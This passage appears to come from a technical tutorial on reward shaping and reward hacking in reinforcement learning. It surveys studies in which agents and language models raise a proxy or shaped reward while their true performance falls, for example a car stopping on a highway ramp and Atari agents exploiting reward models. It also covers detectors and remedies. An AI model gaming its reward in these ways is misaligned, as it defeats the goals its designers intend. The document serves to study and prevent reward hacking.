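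The control's true return is also a reasonable threshold for calling something reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition needs a threshold, because an agent can fall short of the best possible true return without hacking its reward. In tasks with very sparse rewards, however, the control may learn almost nothing, so an agent can easily beat it while still exploiting the bonus.

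### Curves that mislead

#### Different scales

If the bonuses are much larger than the true rewards, the true return can look flat on a shared axis even when it is falling. Separate axes solve this, but stretching one of them can make the two curves look parallel. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead scales the true return against a reference policy, so a score below zero means the agent does worse than that policy. It also cuts off scores below −1 to keep its graphs readable, which hides any further decline.

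Shaped returns are not comparable between agents trained with different bonuses, so we can judge which bonus produced the better agent only by true return. For example, doubling the corridor's bonus would raise the direct walk's shaped return from 8 to 20 without making the walk any shorter.

#### Exploration noise

During training, most agents take some random actions to explore. These actions sometimes steer the car off the road, so a policy that drives well can have poor training returns. Separate evaluation episodes avoid this if the designer turns off the extra randomness.

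Some algorithms also reward randomness. Soft actor-critic, a common method for controlling robots, adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, which MacGlashan and colleagues treat as one more reward term. The designer should log this bonus too, but keep it out of the true return.

#### Clipping and normalisation

Many learning programs alter the reward before the agent learns from it. Suppose a program clips every reward in the corridor to between −1 and 1. A step forward, originally worth −1 + 3 = 2, is then worth 1, and a step back is still worth −1. The direct walk and the 100-step pacing route both have a return of 4 after clipping, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The logged shaped returns are still 8 and 56, which would suggest a strong incentive to pace.

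*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) normalises and clips the task reward before adding a bonus for actions that meet an alignment objective. Clipping limits how much a disaster in the task can reduce the agent's reward, while the bonus keeps its full size. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that normalising the combined reward during training can also change the relative weight of its parts. The designer should calculate the true return from the raw rewards, and log the altered reward as a third curve to see what the agent is optimising.

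#### A true return stuck at zero

Rewards that match the task exactly are often sparse, as Booth and colleagues observe, so the true return can stay at zero for a long time while the agent learns useful skills. In the study of search agents, rewarding only exact answers led to a late rise in accuracy in the longest of the three runs.

Small evaluation batches add to the uncertainty. An agent that succeeds 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing all 20 episodes in a batch. Larger batches help, and so does a finer measure of progress, such as how often the agent unlocks the door. The agent can't learn to exploit that measure if it never trains on it.

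#### Rare failures

A respectable mean return can hide crashes, as in Knox's example of a car that crashes on one trip in ten. Plotting the crash rate and the worst returns alongside the mean reveals these crashes if they occur during evaluation. If a car crashes on 1 percent of its trips, 20 evaluation episodes have an 82 percent chance of containing no crash.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking even where the proxy and true rewards had a significant positive correlation, so a correlation between the two returns is not a safe substitute for the curves.

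### When a harmless bonus moves the curves apart

The bonuses in potential-based shaping cancel when they are discounted, but designers usually plot undiscounted returns. If γ is below 1, the undiscounted bonuses do not cancel completely. For an episode that ends in a state with a potential of zero, they add up to

−Φ(first state) − (1 − γ) × (sum of the potentials of all the states in between)

The second part depends on the route and on how long the agent takes. In the repaired corridor, the potentials are −12, −9, −6, −3 and 0, and γ = 0.99. On the direct walk, the potentials of the states visited after the start sum to −18, so the undiscounted bonuses total 12 + 0.01 × 18 = 12.18. On the pacing route, the sum is −1,026 and the undiscounted bonuses total 22.26. The discounted total is exactly 12 for both routes.

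As an agent learns to stop pacing, the gap between its plotted curves therefore shrinks by about 10. In other tasks the gap can grow as the agent improves. If a robot learns to stay upright for longer in states with a potential of about −100, each extra step adds about 1 to the gap. The shaping is harmless, but a designer who watches only the gap might mistake its growth for proxy optimisation.

To check that the shaping is implemented correctly, the designer can plot the discounted sum of the bonuses alongside the undiscounted true return, which measures performance. For correct potential-based shaping, this sum is always −Φ(first state), so it stays flat if every evaluation episode starts in the same state. A change then suggests a bug, such as a final state whose potential is not zero.

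Potential-based shaping is also useful in experiments on other reward flaws. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a known flaw into a cleaning robot's reward and guides the robot with potential-based bonuses, so that the shaping does not add a second source of disagreement with the true reward.

### Finding the term at fault

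#### A curve for each term

Many training rewards contain several shaping terms. If the designer logs each term separately, they can see which ones account for a change in the shaped return. When the gentle driver in the earlier example stopped changing lanes, its fuel cost stayed the same, its collision cost worsened by 3 and its lane-change penalty improved by 5, which suggests that it was exploiting the lane-change penalty.

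*Eureka* (2023), a system in which a language model writes reward functions, keeps this kind of log automatically. Each reward function has to expose its components, and Eureka records them at checkpoints along with a task score. The score alone would show how well a reward worked but not why.

*DrEureka* (2024) gives its language model rules for reading the log. If the task score is always near zero, the model must rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes during training, the agent cannot optimise it, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a component is much larger than the others, the model needs to rescale it.

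These totals depend partly on episode length, because a robot that stays up longer collects more of every per-step reward and penalty. In one *DrEureka* log, a balance reward rises from 8 to 180 during training, a height reward from 12 to 222, and a penalty for jerky actions from 1.3 to 72. Part of this growth may come from longer episodes. But the penalty grew about 56-fold and the balance reward only 22-fold, so the robot's movements probably became jerkier as well. Dividing each total by episode length would separate the two effects.

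Recent work still gives such logs to language models. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a version of Eureka's method as a baseline, with GPT-6 Astra reading the component statistics and feedback on the task. *RDA* (2026) also has its model look at the agent's trajectories to diagnose what went wrong and identify which parts of the task the agent completed. A human designer should also look at trajectories, because a graph can show that a bonus is growing but not what the agent does to earn it.

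It also helps to know which failures to look for. When Wang and colleagues gave their language model only the success rate and mean return, its revised rewards led to 12 percent success on KeyCorridor. Adding a general list of common reward mistakes raised this to 71 percent, and adding specific warnings as well raised it to 87 percent, though the second increase could be due to chance.

#### Separate value estimates

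A reward term can be large without affecting what the agent does. For example, a constant reward of 100 at every step of a fixed-length episode would dominate the graph but give the agent no reason to choose one action over another.

MacGlashan and colleagues measure the effect on decisions more directly. When the reward is a sum of terms, the action value is also a sum:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

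where Qᵢ is the expected future reward from term i under the agent's current policy and wᵢ is that term's weight. The researchers trained a network to estimate every Qᵢ separately. They then defined a term's *influence* as the amount by which removing it would change the direction in which the agent adjusts its action. In practice, this depends on how steeply wᵢQᵢ rises or falls as the action changes. The term that always pays 100 has a flat Qᵢ and therefore no influence.

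Influence also provides a test for potential-based shaping. The value of such a bonus is −Φ(s) for every action, so its influence should be zero once the agent's value estimates are accurate. If a shaping term keeps a large influence, either it is changing the agent's preferences or the estimates are still wrong.

In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent might be relying on them too heavily. The estimates also revealed a problem unrelated to the reward's design. The game gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait, so the agent could not predict when the reward would come. Telling it how long it had been motionless made the predictions much more accurate.

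Their other main example was a two-legged robot on an obstacle course, which tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent predicted almost no reward from moving. When the researchers started with a much smaller falling penalty and raised it gradually, the robot made more progress early on. From the total return alone, a designer might have concluded that the robot needed a larger bonus for walking.

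Learning many values is harder than learning one, and a simple version of the method performed clearly worse than the ordinary algorithm. After two changes to the training procedure, it performed about as well. The estimates describe only what the agent expects under its current policy, and those expectations may be wrong. They also can't be used to predict what the agent would learn if the designer changed the weights.

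#### Removing one term at a time

To find out what an agent would learn without a reward term, the designer has to remove the term and train again. This is called an *ablation*, and it takes many training runs because each term needs its own set. Terms can also interact, so the effect of removing one may depend on which others are present.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* tested two shaping terms in all four combinations. One rewarded the agent for finishing in fewer rounds, and the other was based on cost. The table shows the success rate on new scenarios after 1,000 training steps.

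| | Without the round bonus | With the round bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Without cost shaping | 83% | 75% |
| With cost shaping | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus lowered success by 8 points with or without cost shaping, so the two terms do not appear to interact. The paper suggests that the agents had started to optimise the number of rounds at the expense of the task. The bonus had looked useful when the researchers compared each reward's best checkpoint. There, agents with the round bonus solved more scenarios within five rounds than agents with cost shaping (80 percent against 67 percent). Each checkpoint had 100 test runs, so chance could easily produce one 8-point difference. Two such differences are stronger evidence, but a designer would still want several training seeds before removing the bonus permanently.

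## When does the true return fall while the training return rises?

The true return starts to fall when an agent can gain more training reward only by doing the task worse. In the corridor, we can calculate where that happens. In larger tasks, researchers have had to find out by training agents on a flawed reward and scoring them on one they trusted more. Most of these experiments replaced the true reward instead of adding a bonus to it, so not all of their results apply to shaping.

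### When the reward model stops learning

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of gameplay clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. A neural network called a *reward model* learned how much reward to give from these comparisons, and the agent trained on its output. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had the better game score. The score was therefore the true reward, and the reward model was a proxy for it.

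Normally the annotator kept comparing clips of the agent's latest behaviour, and the reward model kept learning from the comparisons. The researchers also froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not play significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should be easier to learn from than a half-trained one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The return from the reward model rose while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

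Some loopholes came from timing. The reward models matched the score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and agents could exploit rewards that came slightly too early or too late. When the annotator kept working, the score sometimes dipped while the reward model's return rose, but the dips were temporary because the annotator could mark down each new trick as it appeared. The paper plots the two returns for only one run per game, so we can't tell from the plots how often such a collapse happens.

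Some runs used human annotators, who introduced shaping even though they were instructed to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which do not lower the score, and the agent became passive. Human labels beat the program's labels only in Beamrider, where Ibarz and colleagues think shaping probably helped.

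### More capable agents

A more capable agent can find exploits that a weaker one misses. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested this with nine flawed rewards in four simulators: highway traffic with a few automated cars, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest of which had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows whether the true return fell.

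| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true return fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
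| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes |

The clearest case is the traffic proxy that rewards average speed. Small networks learned to merge an automated car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway never had to brake, so average speed rose, but average commute time got much worse because the stopped car's passengers never arrived. A designer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change. The researchers call such sudden changes in behaviour *phase transitions*.

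The true return fell for one of the four proxies that had the right terms but the wrong weights. It fell for four of the five that measured the wrong quantity or measured the right one in too few places. This suggests that wrong weights are less likely than wrong measurements to lower the true return, but nine cases are too few to be sure.

Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy return stayed about the same and its true return fell. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, also lowered the true return slightly. But greater capability sometimes helped. In Riverraid, larger networks trained to survive without shooting flew more skilfully and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

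Most of these graphs have network size on the horizontal axis, so they are not learning curves. The exception is the graph for the Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement, which shows that longer training first raised the true return and then lowered it. The table lists this proxy as harmless, presumably because its classifications come from the experiments on network size. A proxy that seems harmless across a range of network sizes may still fail with longer training.

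The glucose result depends on which reward we call true. Here the true reward was the patient's expected cost, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. *Correlated Proxies* also uses a glucose simulator, but treats health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the flaw in the proxy. Under that definition, spending more on insulin to protect the patient would be a success.

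### A formula for the rise and fall

The most detailed measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the *gold reward*, a trusted score that stands in for human judgement and is not used to train the language model directly. They used it to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

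They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the optimised model π and the original model π₀ is

KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π

The KL divergence is 0 if the two models are identical. If the optimised model makes each of its responses about 7.4 times as likely as the original did, it is about 2, because ln 7.4 ≈ 2.

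One way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the original model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The other way is reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold score closely followed two curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

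Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly further optimisation offsets them. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and the gain is 1. Reaching it means choosing from about 147 responses. The gain would fall to zero at d = 4, but that would take about 24 million responses. If β were 0.5, the peak would come at about 6 responses, with half the gain. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

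Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

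One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 responses, an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, the answer with the highest proxy score was a muddled one about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold reward is more reliable than the proxy on average, but it is sometimes wrong too.

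A more capable language model did not exploit its proxy more, unlike in the traffic simulator. In a comparison of only two sizes, a model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

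### What later experiments have changed

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The results therefore support a peak more strongly than they support the formula's logarithm.

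Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model optimisation as choosing the best of many responses, whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, using M noisy comparisons. If the KL divergence can be at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

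σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, moving further from the original model can't add to the gain unless there are more comparisons to learn from. The improvement from extra data is slow. If p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in gold score and fitted better than the alternatives. They conclude that designers should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their ceiling levels off rather than falling, so it doesn't predict how much an agent would lose by optimising the proxy too far.

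A proxy's accuracy before training also poorly predicts what happens during training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. The proxy was a smaller judge model that compared pairs of new stories, and a fixed judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the gold ratings. One 4-billion-parameter judge, trained to reason before giving its verdict, agreed with the gold judge on 83 percent of a fixed set of human-written stories. The story writer trained on its verdicts reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. An untrained version of the same judge agreed with the gold judge only 60 percent of the time, but the story writer trained on its verdicts had a gold rating of 542 at that step.

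Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed stories but produced better writers in seven of eight comparisons. This may be partly because the gold judge also answered without reasoning and was trained on Reddit votes. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. Earlier experiments with other models and gold scores found the same rise and fall, so that pattern is easier to accept.

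*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* also found that the positive correlations between proxy and true rewards weakened with training. They were lower at the checkpoint with the highest proxy return than when training was less than 1 percent complete.

### Detecting the fall automatically

Comparing the two returns requires a true reward that can score every episode. The same researchers also looked for a way to detect bad policies without one. Their three detectors measured how differently a policy behaved from a trusted policy with acceptable performance. Each detector was scored on how often it ranked a bad policy above a good one, with 50 percent being chance. The scores were between 45 and 89 percent on five tasks, and each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and one researcher had decided which counted as bad.

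If the true reward is available, a program can monitor it alongside the proxy reward and flag possible reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and tested them on Atari games, MuJoCo simulated robots, gridworlds and three environments designed to provoke reward hacking. One detector flags an episode if the correlation between the proxy and true rewards falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. Another checks for unusual ratios between the two rewards. Together, the detectors found 82 percent of the hacked episodes, and 78 percent of the episodes they flagged were hacked.

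Those percentages come from 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts, who agreed well with each other. The full collection has 15,247 episodes, but each of the other 13,091 counted as hacked if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling is circular. Patterns in the full collection may reflect what the detectors flag, so the collection is weak evidence about how common reward hacking is.

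The study's three applications (a recommender system, a competitive game and a robot controller) were also simulations. Experts checked the true objectives by acting as users, developers and business managers, so the results don't establish how the detectors would perform with real users, whose interests are harder to write down.

### Why almost any imperfect proxy can fail

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This means the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, though one may rank them equally when the other does not.

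Being unhackable is a stricter condition than having the right optimal policy. In the corridor, a bonus of 1.5 per step towards the goal makes the direct walk optimal, but the shaped reward is still hackable. Suppose one agent pushes against the end wall 10 times and then walks to the goal, and another paces back and forth 10 times before walking to the goal.

| Behaviour | True return | Shaped return |
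|---|---|---|
| Push against the wall 10 times, then walk to the goal | −14 | −8 |
| Pace back and forth 10 times, then walk to the goal | −24 | −3 |

An agent that switched from the first behaviour to the second would raise its shaped return and lower its true return, even if it later learned the direct walk. With the potential-based bonus from the repaired corridor, the shaped return is always 12 above the true return, so no change in behaviour can raise one and lower the other.

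If an agent may use any stochastic policy (one that chooses actions with some probability), a proxy is unhackable if and only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. If no policy is best under both rewards, then the rewards rank the best policy under one and the best policy under the other in opposite orders. Otherwise, suppose that the rewards share a best policy, worth 1 under both, and a worst policy, worth 0 under both. A third policy has a true return of 0.7 and a proxy return of 0.4. Let the agent follow the best policy with a probability of 0.55 and the worst one otherwise. This mixture is worth 0.55 under both rewards, so it is worse than the third policy under the true reward but better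 under the proxy. Some pair of policies will be ranked in opposite orders like this unless every policy has the same value under both rewards once we put them on the same scale.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary policies, which can't make one random choice at the start of an episode and follow it throughout. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

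The exception is a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, there is always a non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if each policy either always or never cleans a given room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward.

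The exception disappears when policies can be random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and never cleans the kitchen, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time. The first robot scores higher than the second under the proxy that ignores the kitchen (0.5 to 0.4) but lower under the true reward (0.5 to 1.4). Many learning algorithms produce policies that choose actions with some probability, so designers usually can't rely on the exception.

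Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability does not account for how likely a failure is. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only two policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite orders are ones no learner would reach. They describe the definition as arguably too strict, and their proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions.

### Why the true return rises first

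Noise in a proxy can cause a gap between the two returns without making the true return fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, outcomes that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy are, on average, 1 point above the mean in true reward. Selecting for higher proxy scores then still raises the true reward, but only half as much as the proxy. A fall needs some other cause, such as a proxy that becomes less accurate as the agent's behaviour changes.

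Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward, so each reward function defines a fixed direction in the space of occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the training return fastest until it hits a face, and then along that face.

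Suppose that in each episode a robot independently chooses whether to deliver a parcel and whether to take a detour. Delivering the parcel has a true reward of 2. Taking the detour has a true reward of −1, but the designer has added a bonus of 2 for it. If x is the probability of delivering and y is the probability of taking the detour, the true return is 2x − y and the training return is 2x + y. The training return rises fastest when x increases twice as quickly as y.

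| Stage | x | y | True return | Training return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The robot always delivers | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At first, better deliveries add more to the robot's true return than detours take away. Once the robot always delivers, it can raise the training return only by taking more detours, which lowers the true return. If training starts inside the solid and the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch of training always raises the true return, so early gains are weak evidence that a reward is sound.

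The researchers measured how often this happens in small gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments. They mixed each true reward with a second, randomly generated reward in different proportions, and calculated policies at increasing levels of optimisation. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often designers' rewards fail.

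#### A rule for stopping early

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose that the designer knows that the angle between the training reward and the unknown true reward is at most θ. Training should stop when

(gain in training return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the training reward's direction)

In the robot example, the angle θ is about 53 degrees, so sin θ = 0.8. The length is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 ≈ 1.79. The gain per unit of distance is 2.24 while the robot is learning to deliver, then drops below the threshold to 1, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak of the true return.

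The rule is conservative because it must work for every true reward within the angle. A true reward of 0.4 for a delivery and 2.2 for a detour would lie at the same 53-degree angle from the training reward, but on the other side, making the detour the more valuable choice. Stopping at the same point would then give a true return of 2.05 instead of 2.6, a loss of about 21 percent.

In the researchers' experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It isn't guaranteed to work if the designer underestimates the angle, and calculating the occupancy measures takes a lot of computation in large environments. A designer who can already calculate the true return doesn't need the rule, because they can see the peak on the learning curve.

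### Staying close to known behaviour

A proxy may look good because its designer is imagining ordinary behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable sign of good traffic as long as people drive normally and don't park on the ramp indefinitely. *Correlated Proxies* builds on this idea by defining reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as a model of human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

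The definition leads to a guarantee for policies that stay close to the reference. If we measure each gain in return in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's occupancy measure differs from the reference policy's. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true return may have fallen.

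The researchers therefore subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return, a technique known as *regularisation*. Language-model training commonly uses a KL penalty on the choice of actions instead. The χ² penalty grows much faster when the agent does something the reference policy rarely did. If the reference policy spends 1 percent of its time in some state and the new policy spends all its time there, the KL divergence between their state distributions is only about 4.6, but χ² is 99. The χ² penalty also compares the states the policies reach, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only their actions. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes a policy's actions, but it can eventually take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

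The table shows the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. In the tomato gridworld, a robot earns true reward for watering plants. The proxy adds a reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. For the chatbot, the two penalties differ only in their formula, because each response is a single decision.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
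|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up below its reference policy on the true reward. The χ² penalty improved on the reference policy in all five tasks, though in the COVID task it still fell far short of training on the true reward. For the chatbot, its advantage over the KL penalty is smaller than the variation between runs. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy would not have. The chatbot has no entry in the last column because its gold reward could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

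### Which results apply to shaping?

The learned reward models in the Atari and language-model experiments are complete substitutes for a true reward. So are some of the handwritten proxies, such as average speed in place of commute time. Other experiments are closer to shaping. Penalising lane changes too little is the same as adding a bonus for each lane change to the true reward. The tomato robot's proxy is the true reward plus a misplaced bonus. Karwowski and colleagues' mixtures are also shaped rewards, apart from a scaling factor, because

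(1 − t)R + tS = (1 − t) × [R + (t/(1 − t))S]

where R is the true reward and S is the second, random reward. A random S is probably a worse bonus than a designer would choose, but a designer's bonus also has a stronger tendency to pull the agent towards particular states.

Theorems about arbitrary pairs of rewards apply in full to shaping, because any training reward R′ equals R + (R′ − R), and we can treat the difference between the proxy R′ and the true reward R as a shaping reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly models learned rewards as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature. It gives an example in which optimising the sum lowers true quality even though the reward had looked predictive in training.

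The fitted curves for language models are harder to apply to handwritten bonuses. A learned reward model tends to become less reliable as the agent moves away from the examples it was trained on, so distance from the original model is a sensible measure of risk. A handwritten bonus gives the same reward wherever its condition is met, so the corridor's +3 is as easy to exploit next to the starting cell as anywhere else. An agent that starts out acting randomly also has no competent original model to stay close to.

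The definition based on correlation can reject a shaped reward even when its bonus is potential-based and so leaves the best policy unchanged. In the repaired corridor, an agent that walks straight to the goal gets a true reward of −1 and a shaped reward of +2 at every step. If we count the goal as a state where the agent then stays and receives 0 under both rewards, the correlation between the two is −1, so the shaped reward fails the test for a reasonable proxy. To use the χ² guarantee with such a bonus, a designer would first have to remove the potential-based part from the training reward and apply the test to what remains.

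## How can training keep the shaping reward from taking over?

A program that calculates the true return during training can use it to control the training as well as to plot progress. All but one of the methods below do this in some form, adjusting, fading or cancelling the bonus without changing the definition of success. They can't be used if the designer has mixed the two rewards into one function.

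### Keeping the best checkpoint

The simplest remedy leaves the training unchanged. The program saves a copy of the policy at every evaluation, and the designer keeps the copy with the highest true return. In the corridor with the faulty bonus of 3, the designer would keep the early policy, which has a true return of −10. Choosing by shaped return would instead select the final policy, which has a true return of −100. Knox and colleagues recommend that the true return match the main metric for evaluating policies, which makes it the obvious score for choosing between copies.

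The selected checkpoint's score is usually too high, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours checkpoints that had lucky evaluation episodes. Suppose 300 checkpoints are all equally good, returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, and each checkpoint gets 20 evaluation episodes. The best score will be about 6 above the real expected return. The designer should therefore run the chosen policy on new episodes before reporting a result.

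This method can't produce a policy that training never reached. The early corridor agent takes 10 steps when 4 would be enough, and no later checkpoint is better.

### Fading the bonus to zero

Another simple method is to multiply the bonus by a weight w that falls during training:

R′ = R + wF

Lowering the shaping weight w to zero during training gives the agent shaping reward while it learns and leaves only the true reward at the end. In the corridor, each cycle of pacing earns 3w − 2, so pacing loses reward once w falls below two thirds. In a sparse task with no step penalty, a cycle earns 3w, which stays positive until w is exactly zero.

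The same idea can soften a penalty that would otherwise teach an untrained agent to avoid the task, as Knox and colleagues suggest for collisions. Suppose a completed trip is worth 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. Adding a shaping reward of 45w for each crash makes the training penalty 50 − 45w, which grows from 5 to its true value of 50 as w falls from 1 to 0. At the start, an agent that crashes on half its trips averages 2.5, so driving is still better than staying parked. With the full penalty it would average −20 and learn to stay parked. But the penalty must not grow faster than the agent improves. If the agent still crashes on 30 percent of its trips when w reaches 0.5, driving averages −1.25 and parking becomes the better choice.

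#### A loop can outlast its bonus

Fading the bonus changes what the agent is rewarded for, but it doesn't ensure that an agent already caught in a loop will leave it. Suppose the corridor agent has learned to step right from cell 0 and left from every other cell. Once the bonus is gone, every episode in which the agent fails to reach the goal has a true return of −100, so it can discover something better only by reaching the goal by accident. If it takes a random action 10 percent of the time, it will reach the goal about once in 160 episodes. Many training programs also reduce random exploration over time, and at 2 percent the agent will reach the goal about once in 20,000 episodes.

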